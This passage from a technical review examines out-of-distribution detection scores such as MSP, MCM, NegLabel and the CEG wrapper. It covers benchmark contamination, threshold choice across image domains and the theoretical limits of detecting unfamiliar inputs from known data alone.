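| MNIST (digits) | 24% | 32% | 32% | 0% | 70% |
| Worst of all 17 | 100% | 98% | 96% | 96% | 89% |

NegLabel had a lower FPR95 than MCM on 14 of the 17 sets, and GL-MCM did on 13. But none of the seven detectors was reliable on every set. NegLabel had the lowest worst-case FPR95, which was still 89%. The Mahalanobis score had the lowest average FPR95, at 34.9%, but it accepted nearly all OOD images on ImageNet-1k. It also needs images of the known classes, though not their labels, because it uses CLIP's predictions instead.

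Changing the vision-language model can also reverse the ranking. De la Jara and colleagues repeated part of the audit with two newer models, SigLIP2 and PE-Core. They compared five scores that use no external words on 13 groups of known classes. In seven of the groups, the best score depended on the model. For CIFAR-10, MaxLogit was best with CLIP and SigLIP2, but MCM was best with PE-Core.

Many of these tests are easy because, except for CIFAR and MNIST, they paired the known classes with a shared collection of OOD images meant for ImageNet. As with the birds earlier, a low FPR95 on satellite images therefore does not measure how well a score detects new classes similar to the known ones. De la Jara and colleagues also did not remove every OOD image that might belong to a known class, so the tests could unfairly count some correct decisions as errors.

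### Why negative labels fail on digits

NegLabel's FPR95 was 13.1 points lower than MCM's on ImageNet-1k, but 6.8 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points higher on MNIST. De la Jara and colleagues traced this to NegLabel's negative labels. Although the selection procedure starts from the known class names, it chose nearly the same negative labels each time, and their overlap with the ImageNet labels was 89.5% to 93.0%. These WordNet words work well for separating ImageNet objects from, say, landscapes, but they are much less useful for separating digits from letters or small pictures of clothing.

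The known images probably add to the problem. CLIP labelled only 38.43% of the MNIST digits correctly, so a handwritten 7 often does not match "seven" much better than it matches other words. Some of the 10,000 negative labels may match it just as well and take a large share of the softmax. This would violate the simplified model's condition that unfamiliar images match negative labels more often than known images do.

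The procedure is also limited on near-OOD images because it discards words that resemble the known classes, and those words would describe near-OOD images best. For instance, when CIFAR-100 supplies the known classes and CIFAR-10 supplies the OOD images, trucks are an unknown class, but "truck" is an unlikely negative label because CIFAR-100 includes buses and pickup trucks. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When the known classes came from datasets of satellite images or textures, NegLabel beat MCM on far-OOD images, which ordinary words describe well, but lost to MCM on unlisted classes from the same dataset.

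The size of NegLabel's failure on CIFAR-100 is uncertain. Hu and colleagues report a far-OOD AUROC of 89.68% for NegLabel, well above MCM's 76.00%, whereas Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found 66.77% for NegLabel and 79.10% for MCM. Both groups used CLIP-B/16 and the same four OOD datasets.

### Combining complementary scores

De la Jara and colleagues propose a wrapper for existing detectors, the Complementary Evidence Guard (CEG). It adds both level (the strength of the best match) and sharpness (how far that match exceeds the average), since MCM keeps only sharpness. It works as follows:

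1. Compute the original detector's score, the level and the sharpness for 1,000 unlabelled images of known classes. Level and sharpness each combine a value for the whole image with one for its patches.
2. For a new image, convert each of the three values into a percentile among those 1,000 images.
3. Use the lowest of the three percentiles as the score.

Suppose an image is at the 60th percentile for MCM, the 70th for sharpness and the 2nd for level. Its score is the lowest of these, 2. An average would be 44, which would hide the weak match. The threshold has to be fairly low to accept 95% of known images. If the three values were independent, it would be about the 1.7th percentile, because 0.983³ ≈ 0.95.

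A user needs another 1,000 unlabelled known images to set the threshold. CEG uses no OOD images or external words, but it needs more than class names. The table gives FPR95 with CLIP-B/16.

| Known classes | MCM | MCM with CEG | NegLabel | NegLabel with CEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 60.0% | 53.9% | 46.2% | 46.0% |
| ImageNet-200 | 32.2% | 28.9% | 29.3% | 26.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4% | 11.5% | 36.1% | 11.9% |
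| CIFAR-100 | 82.4% | 56.8% | 88.7% | 59.4% |
| MNIST | 30.8% | 16.0% | 69.0% | 15.8% |
| Weighted average | 42.6% | 30.5% | 56.4% | 29.2% |

The weighted average counts ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST equally. For MCM, most of the gain comes from restoring the level, which alone lowers the average to 32.0%. Replacing level and sharpness with random noise raises it to 54.1%, so adding more reasons to reject an image does not by itself help. CEG also makes the choice of detector matter less, shrinking the gap between the best and worst averages among five scores that use no external words from 29.9 points to 3.3.

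De la Jara and colleagues developed CEG on smaller samples of the same five tasks, so the results in the table are not an independent test. They then tried it with SigLIP2 and PE-Core without changing its settings. The average for MCM improved with both models, but five of the ten individual results got worse. On ImageNet-1k with SigLIP2, for example, FPR95 rose from 52.1% to 58.5%.

They also tried a milder version, which weights the original detector's percentile by two-thirds and the lowest percentile by one-third. Across three detectors and nine models, its largest increase in FPR95 was 1.0 points, compared with 16.0 for full CEG. But it reduced the average improvement from 5.7 points to 1.5, and they chose its weights after seeing where the full version had failed.

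## How do the two scores perform on open-world images, and where should the threshold go?

Most of the results so far come from a few OOD test sets, and many of these sets have two faults. Some of their "unknown" images show known classes, and others differ from the known images in style or source as well as in class.

### Known classes in the OOD sets

*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) distinguishes two ways known classes get into an OOD set. In categorical contamination, a whole OOD class overlaps with a known one, as "hayfield" does with the ImageNet class "hay". In incidental contamination, an OOD image happens to contain a known object, such as an airplane in a photograph of the sky.

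The NINCO paper inspected 400 images from each of 11 OOD sets often paired with ImageNet-1k and removed every image that contained a known object. This left 2,715 of the 4,400 images, or 62%.

When an OOD test set is contaminated with images of known objects, the benchmark counts correct decisions as errors. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 images in an OOD set show a known object. A good detector accepts 95% of those 300 (285 images) and wrongly accepts 10% of the other 700 (70 images). The benchmark counts all 355 as errors, so the measured FPR95 is 35.5% instead of 10%.

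*Fi-ImageNet-1k* compares the full sets with the cleaned samples, using the large vision transformer EVA-02 and the best of 21 post-hoc scores for each set.

| OOD set | Images kept out of 400 | FPR95, full set | FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 383 | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 368 | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Textures | 288 | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| SSB-hard | 208 | 33.1% | 24.0% |
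| Places | 153 | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Average of all 11 sets | 247 | 22.6% | 12.2% |

Cleaning nearly halved the same network's average error rate and shrank the differences between sets. Textures and Places look much harder than OpenImage-O at full size, but only moderately harder after cleaning.

About 62% of the inspected Places images contained a known object, yet the detector accepted only 25.3% of the full set, so it must have flagged most of the images that contained one. The known object was probably often a small part of the scene, and whether a detector should accept such an image depends on the application. GL-MCM, which checks every part of a picture for known objects, would score worse on Places whenever it found one.

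NINCO and ImageNet-OOD exclude known classes by inspection, but NINCO covers only 64 classes, and its images came from a different process than ImageNet-1k's. ImageNet-OOD comes from the larger ImageNet-21K, which developers often use to pre-train classifiers. Krumpl and colleagues warn that this pre-training may have included similar images, which would make detection look better than it is.

Results for two networks in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* are consistent with this concern. EVA-02 was fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K, while DINOv3 was trained without labels on a different collection. Their best FPR95 on NINCO was almost the same, at 16.9% for EVA-02 and 18.1% for DINOv3, but on ImageNet-OOD it was 18.8% for EVA-02 and 38.4% for DINOv3. The networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

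### OOD images inside ImageNet

*Fi-ImageNet-1k*, from September 2026, avoids the difference in source by taking its OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set. Earlier in the year, a project called ReImageNet had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Its annotators had marked 474 of these as belonging to no ImageNet class and 2,123 as uncertain. The new study checked each one:

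1. Annotators received a description of the image from the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, the known classes that a vision-language model ranked closest, and a list of classes that people often confuse with the original label.
2. Two annotators judged the image separately as OOD, known or ambiguous. To call it OOD, they had to name the object and find no known object anywhere in the picture.
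3. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them. The image counted as ambiguous unless all three reached agreement.

This produced 655 OOD images from 522 classes. Another 962 images showed a known class, and 980 remained ambiguous. The new annotators found a known object in 197 of the 474 images that ReImageNet had placed outside every class. Careful people evidently disagree about which images are OOD, so any estimate of contamination depends partly on who does the checking.

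Just over half of the 655 images show something closely related to their label, such as a tayra labelled "weasel" or a diesel locomotive labelled "electric locomotive". Others are more loosely related to theirs, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool".

The table gives the FPR95 of eight classifiers. The study's supervised "MCM" compares an image's features with the average features of each class's training images, then applies a softmax. Unlike the zero-shot score of the same name, it needs labelled images and uses no text.

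| Classifier | MSP | Class averages ("MCM") | Best of 21 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.8% | 83.1% | 80.2% |
| SwinV2-B | 78.0% | 80.8% | 73.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 78.0% | 76.6% | 69.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.3% | 77.7% | 69.0% |
| DINOv2-g, linear probe | 79.1% | 70.4% | 68.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 77.3% | 70.7% | 67.8% |
| EVA-02-L | 70.5% | 67.9% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, linear probe | 80.2% | 67.2% | 64.4% |

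MSP accepted between 70.5% and 85.8% of the unknown images, with an average of 78.4%. The results in the last column are somewhat optimistic because the best score for each network was chosen after the test. But using the relative version of Mahalanobis++ for every network does nearly as well, with an average of 70.3%. It had a lower FPR95 than MSP on all eight networks, and its average AUROC was 79.6%, compared with 74.0% for MSP. Feature distances therefore improve on MSP for very similar new classes, although they still accept most of the unknown images.

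MaxLogit's average AUROC was 74.3%, almost the same as MSP's, but its average FPR95 was 4.5 points lower. This is probably because MaxLogit ranks misclassified known images higher than MSP does, as it did on ImageNet-OOD, and many of the low-scoring known images that set the 95% threshold are likely misclassified.

With 655 images, the 95% margin of error on a single FPR95 figure is up to 3.9 points, so the top few scores can't be ranked reliably. That margin is still far too small to explain the gap between this set and NINCO, where EVA-02's best score accepted only 16.9%. None of the 22 other classifiers tested with the same 21 scores got below DINOv3's 64.4%.

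Zero-shot MCM did about as badly as MSP. At a temperature of 0.01, its FPR95 averaged 79.7% on the open-world images over eight vision-language models, compared with 60.9% on NINCO and 41.8% on the iNaturalist plants. It did worse on close relatives of known classes (83.1%) than on the other images (75.6%). GL-MCM was the best of seven image-text scores for CLIP-B/16, with an FPR95 of 87.0%. The lowest FPR95 for any model with any of these scores was 71.8%.

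Negative labels helped most when they were close to the known classes. NegLabel's usual WordNet words gave an average FPR95 of 74.6%. The researchers then asked GPT-5.4 for 20 visually similar categories for each known class, such as "dutch shepherd" for "german shepherd", and the average fell to 58.6%. The lowest figure for any usable combination of model and score was 51.2%, from SigLIP2 with both sets of words. But the similar categories worked poorly on images far from the known classes, raising the average FPR95 on the iNaturalist plants from 1.2% to 40.4%.

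When the researchers used the correct names of the 522 unknown classes as negative labels, the average fell to 13.8%, and the figure for SigLIP2 fell to 6.0%. A real detector cannot know these names in advance, but the result shows that the models' image features contain most of the information needed to separate the classes, and that MCM loses much of it by comparing images only with the known names.

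Fi-ImageNet-1k is hard by construction because every image in it had already fooled the people who labelled ImageNet. Its results measure performance on the most confusable unknown images, not the average one a deployed classifier would meet. The training images went through the same labelling process, so some classifiers may have learned from similar mistakes, such as tayras labelled "weasel".

### Animals, plankton, food and medical scans

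Results outside ImageNet vary widely. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues, 2025) tested MSP on animal photographs, many of them from camera traps. The researchers froze the image network of BioCLIP 2, a vision-language model for biology, and trained a small classifier on its features, once for 10 groups of African animals and once for 18 groups found in Sweden. The out-of-distribution images showed other species, such as zebras, giraffes and baboons, chosen to resemble the animals in the training groups.

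| Score | African AUROC | African FPR95 | Swedish AUROC | Swedish FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.13% | 19.22% | 91.22% | 28.86% |
| ViM | 93.52% | 14.36% | 94.27% | 16.24% |
| NNGuide | 92.85% | 28.67% | 97.82% | 8.81% |
| PostMax | 94.21% | 18.29% | 80.62% | 58.49% |
| SCALE | 60.70% | 85.76% | 45.76% | 97.16% |
| Agreement score | 93.41% | 14.85% | 95.35% | 16.66% |

The agreement score, Huo and colleagues' own method, checks whether distances to the class averages indicate the same class as the softmax. PostMax is described below. MSP's AUROC was close to the best on the African animals and well below it on the Swedish ones. The unknown animals in the Swedish test came largely from African collections, so differences in landscape or camera may have helped scores such as NNGuide. SCALE, which led the ImageNet benchmark, was nearly useless on both sets.

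The task was easier than real monitoring in some ways. The researchers cropped each animal out of its picture and removed images that were very dark, very bright or showed several animals. The frozen network's original training data probably also included many of the "unknown" species.

In *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on frozen DINOv2 features for three plankton datasets. The unknown images showed other organisms as well as bubbles, fibres and similar debris. MSP had a higher AUROC than Energy and several distance scores on all three datasets. It reached 91.64% on Baltic zooplankton, 88.28% on Baltic phytoplankton and 89.32% on plankton from a Swiss lake.

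Even so, 28.0%, 50.4% and 38.5% of the unknown images in the three datasets had a top probability of at least 90%. The classifier also made systematic mistakes, such as labelling most bivalves as gastropods and many fibres as copepods, a group of small crustaceans. These errors do not cancel out in a count of species, so a sample full of bivalves appears to contain many gastropods.

MSP was among the worst-performing scores on industrial sorting images. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl and colleagues photographed over 3.1 million objects, mostly food, as they fell through a sorting machine against a plain blue background. They defined four tasks, whose known classes were 7 types of almond product, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seeds and kernels, and 324 classes of food. Small networks trained on these classes reached 93% to 96% accuracy and were fairly well calibrated.

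Across all tasks and OOD groups, MSP's FPR95 averaged 62.26%, compared with 54.20% for MaxLogit, 29.14% for nearest neighbours and 13.98% for GRAM. MSP accepted 68.81% of images of other kinds of food. It also accepted 57.20% of images from unrelated sources such as ImageNet and Places, which look nothing like wheat on a blue background. GRAM accepted almost none of these.

The known images here all have the same background, lighting and camera, so features vary little within each class. This gives an advantage to scores that measure deviations in features. The opposite holds for ImageNet, because its photographs are varied. GRAM still made mistakes that a person would not make. In one of the almond experiments, it accepted 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts at the 95% setting.

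MCM has had less testing of this kind, and its results on medical images are poor. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* used models trained on medical images and text, with two known classes in each task. It counts a known condition in an unfamiliar kind of scan as OOD. The table gives MCM's AUROC for three types of OOD image.

| Model and known classes | New disease | Other kind of scan or tissue | ImageNet photographs |
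|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR: healthy eye, diabetic retinopathy | 53.9% | 42.4% | 76.4% |
| UniMed-CLIP: normal chest X-ray, pneumonia | 53.7% | 75.9% | 62.9% |
| QuiltNet: benign lung tissue, adenocarcinoma | 55.9% | 39.8% | 51.9% |

For new diseases, all three results are barely above chance. With two names, MCM depends only on the gap between the two similarities, so it can accept a photograph of a dog even if the photograph matches both "benign" and "adenocarcinoma" very weakly. The highest similarity alone reached an AUROC of 83.2% on ImageNet photographs with QuiltNet, compared with 51.9% for MCM. It still performed poorly on new diseases, with AUROCs between 40.3% and 60.9%.

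The chest X-ray test is also contaminated, because the new disease was COVID-19 pneumonia and "pneumonia" was one of the two known names. Accepting these X-rays is therefore reasonable for a model that matches images with names.

More detailed prompts, which describe features such as the type and location of damage, raised FLAIR's AUROC to 66.7% for new diseases and 87.7% for other kinds of scan. But they lowered UniMed-CLIP's AUROC on ImageNet photographs from 62.9% to 35.1%.

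### How many alarms are right?

AUROC and FPR95 do not show how useful a detector's alarms are, because that depends on how common unknown images are. Suppose a system processes 10,000 images, of which 1% are OOD, and its detector has an FPR95 of 40%:

- 9,900 images are ID, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of them, which is 495.
- 100 images are OOD, and the detector flags 60% of them, which is 60.

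The detector raises 555 alarms, of which 60 (11%) are correct. It also accepts 40 OOD images. If 20% of the images were OOD, the same detector would raise 1,600 alarms, of which 1,200 (75%) would be correct.

A better score helps little at this setting. In the first case, even a detector that caught every OOD image would raise 595 alarms, and only 17% of them would be correct, because it would still reject 5% of the known images. To raise the share of correct alarms much further, the user has to accept more than 95% of the known images.

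Krumpl and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting FPR99, the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 99% of ID images. They argue that throwing away 5% of good products is usually unacceptable. The table applies their average error rates for MSP and GRAM to the same 10,000 images.

| Score and threshold | OOD images caught, out of 100 | Total alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
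|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, accepting 95% of ID images | 38 | 533 | 7% |
| MSP, accepting 99% | 19 | 118 | 16% |
| GRAM, accepting 95% | 86 | 581 | 15% |
| GRAM, accepting 99% | 77 | 176 | 44% |

With GRAM, the stricter score, moving the threshold removes 405 alarms and loses 9 of the 86 detections. With MSP, it loses half of the detections. Two detectors can therefore have alarms of similar quality at one threshold and differ greatly at another.

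Estimating the 99% threshold takes many known images. With 1,000 of them, the ten lowest scores determine it, so a few mislabelled or damaged images can shift it noticeably. The four tasks in ICONIC-444 have between 2,700 and 104,400 known test images.

### What the threshold costs in accuracy

In *DeepTaxon*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026) show how much the result for one score can change with the threshold. They trained a classifier to recognise 10,000 species from the iNaturalist collection and used MSP to flag images of anything else. The first threshold was the lowest MSP of any training image, which rejects almost nothing and leaves accuracy unchanged. The second, chosen on separate validation images, was the strictest that lowered accuracy by no more than 5% of its original value.

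The table shows results for a large vision transformer: its accuracy on known species and the share of images from unlisted classes that were flagged as new. The flower, butterfly and dog images come only from classes outside the 10,000 species.

| Method | Accuracy | Flowers | Butterflies | Dogs | Food | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, first threshold | 39.30% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 23.2% | 46.4% | 59.3% |
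| MSP, second threshold | 38.24% | 26.2% | 9.2% | 33.1% | 74.5% | 77.0% | 92.9% |
| DeepTaxon | 60.07% | 49.4% | 15.6% | 42.9% | 95.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The first threshold is a poor choice because it depends on a single training image, the most doubtful one. The second detects many more unknown images and lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point, but it still misses most of the flowers, butterflies and dogs.

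Accuracy falls only slightly, but the threshold may still reject many known images. The classifier mislabels about 61% of them, and rejecting those does not lower its accuracy. If the threshold rejected half of the mislabeled images, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms per 10,000 known images without changing the accuracy in the table. Wang and colleagues do not report how many known images each threshold rejects. These alarms would be correct for failure detection, but someone looking for new species would have to sort through them to find any.

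DeepTaxon searches an image library for the 16 species most similar to the new image, and a fine-tuned vision-language model compares the image with four photographs of each. The model then names a species or labels the image a discovery. DeepTaxon did better than MSP in every column, but it needs the image library, additional training and far more computation per image.

### Choosing a threshold for counts

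Some users care less about single images than about the composition of the whole set. Ecologists, for instance, want to know what share of a water sample each type of plankton makes up. Chen and colleagues therefore judge a threshold by the error in the estimated composition. They add up the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares, including a share for "unknown", and divide by two.

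Suppose a sample contains 50% copepods, 30% gastropods and 20% unknown organisms. A lenient threshold accepts most of the unknown organisms as gastropods, giving estimates of 50%, 45% and 5%. The error is (0 + 15 + 15)/2 = 15%. A strict threshold also rejects many known animals, giving estimates of 30%, 15% and 55% and an error of (20 + 15 + 35)/2 = 35%. The first result falsely suggests a bloom of gastropods, and the second a decline in both groups.

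Chen and colleagues tested four ways of choosing the MSP threshold from validation images and applied each to artificial samples of 500 test images. F1 combines precision and recall for unknown images in one number. The last of the four methods tries many thresholds on artificial validation samples and keeps the one with the smallest composition error.

| Rule for choosing the threshold | Baltic zooplankton | Baltic phytoplankton | Lake plankton |
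|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 95% of known images | 13.5% | 15.4% | 12.1% |
| Highest F1 | 49.8% | 27.1% | 15.3% |
| Reject 95% of unknown images | 69.5% | 42.4% | 52.2% |
| Smallest composition error | 11.8% | 14.2% | 12.0% |

The rules designed to catch unknown images harmed the counts most because they also removed real organisms. On the Baltic zooplankton, the F1 threshold accepted only 43% of the known test images, compared with 92% for the threshold chosen by composition error.

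With the third rule, too, a threshold chosen on one set of unknown images can fail on another. On the zooplankton test images, a threshold that rejects 95% of the unknown images would also reject about 31% of the known ones, but the threshold chosen on the validation images rejected more than two-thirds of the known ones. The validation set contained different unknown species, which were presumably harder to distinguish from the known ones.

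Choosing the threshold by composition error was only slightly better than accepting 95% of known images, and on the lake plankton the two were practically equal. The benefit mostly appeared when at least 20% of a sample was unknown, and it depended on realistic validation samples. When Chen and colleagues built samples with the natural frequencies in each set, the unknown share was 10% in validation and 71% in testing, and the chosen threshold did not transfer well. Accepting a fixed share of known images is a reasonable default because it requires no guess about the unknown ones.

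The best score can also depend on the goal. On the lake plankton, MSP had the highest AUROC, but a distance to the class averages gave a lower composition error, 9.1% compared with 12.0% for MSP.

### Predicting a threshold in advance

A user who does have some idea of the unknown images can include them in the choice. Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, object that AUROC gives an engineer no threshold to use, and that some studies tune thresholds on the test set. They propose measuring

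accuracy(θ) = α · C(θ) + (1 − α) · U(θ),

where θ is the threshold, C is the share of known images that the system accepts and labels correctly, and U is the share of unknown images that it rejects. The weight α can reflect how common known images are expected to be. The engineer picks θ on validation images, using a substitute set of unknown images, and then applies it unchanged to test images with other unknown classes.

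The formula shows the effect of the base rate. Suppose a classifier labels 80% of known images correctly if it accepts everything. With a threshold, it accepts and correctly labels 79% of known images and rejects 60% of unknown ones. If 1% of images are unknown, accepting everything gives 0.99 × 80% = 79.2%, and the threshold gives 0.99 × 79% + 0.01 × 60% = 78.8%, so using no detector is slightly better. If half of the images are unknown, accepting everything gives 40% and the threshold gives 69.5%.

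This calculation treats every mistake as equally bad. If accepting an unknown image is much worse than rejecting a known one, as when checking food for glass, the user should give U more weight than its frequency alone justifies. The same reasoning applies to MSP and MCM because the formula works with any score.

PostMax, the score Cruz and colleagues introduce alongside the measure, divides the highest logit by the length of the feature vector. It then converts the result to a probability using a distribution fitted to correctly classified training images. The conversion never reverses the order of two images, so any improvement in AUROC must come from the division.

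The division helps if unknown images have longer feature vectors than known ones. Cruz and colleagues found this on large ImageNet networks, whereas the explanation of MSP given earlier implies that unknown images have weaker features. They note that studies on small datasets such as CIFAR had found the opposite of their result. In Huo and colleagues' wildlife tests, PostMax had the highest AUROC on the African animals but scored more than 10 points below MSP on the Swedish ones. Users should therefore check whether unknown images have longer feature vectors on their own network before relying on PostMax.

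## Can a confidence score tell that an input is unfamiliar?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that MSP and every other score computed from a classifier that has seen only the known classes measure the wrong thing. A new-class detector has to determine whether an image belongs to any known class, but MSP measures how clearly one known class beats the others. If so, a better threshold or a cleaner test set cannot help much.

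In their simplest example, Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and tested it on photographs of dogs. It confidently labelled dogs as trucks, and its confidence had nearly the same distribution on dogs as on real trucks, so no MSP threshold could separate the two groups well. Like the classifier for dogs and vehicles in the first section, the network did not have to learn what sets the new class apart, and a dog may share some of the features that indicate a truck. The researchers conclude that no uncertainty-based method could separate the dogs from the trucks. That follows for MSP and entropy, but MaxLogit and Energy also depend on the overall level of the logits, which could differ between dogs and trucks even if the probabilities match.

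A rule of probability makes the objection more precise. For any image,

P(label is right) = P(image is from a known class) × P(label is right if the image is from a known class).

A well-calibrated maximum softmax probability (MSP) estimates only how likely the label is to be right if the image belongs to a known class. If dogs are not a known class, a photo of a dog might still get an MSP of 98%, even though the label must be wrong. Training can't teach the classifier how likely a new image is to belong to a known class, because all the training images do.

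Known images can also have low confidence, as the laptop photograph did earlier. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a keyboard and a mouse on a desk. Li and colleagues took images for which human annotators had accepted several labels and compared them with ImageNet-OOD. Scores based on the logits separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%. Li and colleagues deliberately used difficult known images, so this figure does not describe ImageNet as a whole.

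Unfamiliar images often have high confidence too. On the "striped" images in Textures, the logit-based scores did about as well as chance. Across 14 models and three OOD sets (ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist), MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and MaxLogit, Energy and entropy also averaged over 60%. Some of these apparent errors are Textures images that contain known objects. But on ImageNet-OOD, which excludes known classes much more carefully, a ResNet-50 still had an FPR95 of 77.4% with MSP and 80.4% with MaxLogit.

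A confidence score that doesn't measure unfamiliarity can still help detect unfamiliar images if it correlates with unfamiliarity. In the earlier tests on ImageNet-OOD, MSP gave the known image a higher score than the unknown one in about 80% of pairs. This correlation can break down without warning, as it did with the dogs, for the reason given in the objection.

### Information that the features lack

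Distances between features have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

To estimate how much useful information features contain, the researchers trained an "Oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both ID and OOD features. A real detector has no such OOD examples. They call the Oracle's remaining error, measured as 1 − AUROC, irreducible. With features from ViT-G/14, the largest DINOv2 model, this error was still over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, which means the Oracle ranked more than one in 20 pairs of ID and OOD images in the wrong order.

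Calling the Oracle's 5% error "irreducible" is too strong, because the Oracle is linear and a more flexible classifier might do better with the same features. Suppose one feature is −1 for cars, 1 for trucks and 0 for dogs. A linear classifier using this feature cannot separate dogs from the two known classes, but the distance to the nearest class separates them perfectly.

Real detectors do much worse than the Oracle, partly because they have no way to identify which features matter. When Li and colleagues used the OOD images to choose the most useful principal directions for the Mahalanobis score, its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average over four ImageNet networks. But on one vision transformer, the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist plants. A user therefore cannot choose the directions this way without knowing what the unfamiliar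 images will look like.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found a similar gap using a different signal, the change in a model's features when parts of its attention mechanism are switched off. In 19 settings, a linear classifier trained with OOD labels reached AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and no detector fitted only to ID data matched it. For newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the labelled classifier reached 88.2% and the detectors only 51% to 60%.

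The same study shows that a faulty benchmark can make a detector seem to have this problem. One detector had an AUROC of 32.6% when the "unknown" documents were memos, although the model had seen memos in training. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

One possible remedy is to train the classifier with an extra class for everything else. Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes and cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but it had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like the known classes.

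Estimating how common an image is among the known ones would not be enough either. Suppose a single feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for known images and on 2 for unknown images. Values of −2 and 2 are equally rare among known images, but 2 is 7.4 times as common among unknown images as among known ones, while −2 is only about 1/400 as common. The best decision depends on both distributions, but an ID-only detector uses only the distribution of known images.

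### High confidence far from the training data

It would help if a classifier's confidence always fell as inputs moved away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a large class of networks the opposite eventually happens. These networks use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, or a close variant. The argument has four steps:

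1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. Multiply an input x by a growing number α. Beyond some value of α, the input αx stays in the same region.
3. In that region, each logit has the form vα + a, where v and a are fixed numbers. If the classes have different values of v, the gaps between their logits eventually grow in proportion to α.
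4. MSP depends only on these gaps, so it approaches 1.

The theorem holds for almost every starting input if no two classes have the same linear function in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network.

Suppose the two logits are 0.2α + 1 and 0.1α + 2, so the gap is 0.1α − 1. MSP is 50% at α = 10, 98.2% at α = 50 and 99.99% at α = 100. With a softmax temperature of 10, MSP still rises towards 100%, but it doesn't reach 98.2% until α = 410.

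Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, so a photograph multiplied by 50 is no longer a valid image. Within that range, Kang and colleagues found in the experiments described earlier that confidence usually falls as images become less familiar. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for ReLU networks but does not show how MSP will rank ordinary photographs.

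The softmax alone does not cause the problem, since Hein and colleagues also proved that the confidence of radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on distances to training examples, approaches 1/K far from the data. MCM avoids unlimited growth by using cosine similarities, which cannot exceed 1. This limits the score but does not ensure that known images score higher than unknown ones.

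### When can a detector learn from known images alone?

Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked in 2022 whether any algorithm could solve the problem from ID data alone. In their definition, detection is learnable if some algorithm gets as close as desired to the lowest error its type of model can achieve, given enough ID examples. It has to do so for every combination of ID and OOD data under consideration. The answer depends on which combinations are allowed:

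| Allowed data | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| Any ID and OOD data | No, except in trivial cases |
| ID and OOD data that never overlap | For neural networks and softmax scores, only if the number of possible inputs is finite |
| A finite number of ID distributions, with bounded inputs | Only if, for each one, a single rule is nearly optimal for its ID data and all its possible OOD data |
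| ID and OOD data separated by a minimum distance | Yes, with a suitable type of model and bounded inputs |

Overlap is a problem because the best decision depends on how common OOD images are. Suppose one kind of image makes up 20% of ID images and 40% of OOD images, and the detector cannot tell which images of this kind are OOD. If 10% of all images are OOD, accepting this kind causes errors on 4% of all images, while rejecting it causes errors on 18%. If 90% are OOD, accepting it causes errors on 36% and rejecting it on 2%. The algorithm cannot learn the share of OOD images from ID training data, so it cannot determine which rule is better.

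Digital images satisfy the condition of finitely many inputs, but this helps little in practice. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR. A detector could memorise every known image and reject everything else, but only with more data than anyone could collect.

Fang and colleagues present their results as theoretical support for MSP, ODIN and Energy. The support is limited, because the theorem shows only that some algorithm can find suitable network weights for the score, and ordinary classifier training may not find them. The theorem also allows the score to come from a different network than the one that classifies the images, whereas post-hoc MSP has to use the classifier as it is.

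*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to AUROC and again concluded that no detector should be expected to work everywhere. The 2022 paper also notes that some near-OOD tasks may not be learnable because their in-distribution and out-of-distribution data may overlap.

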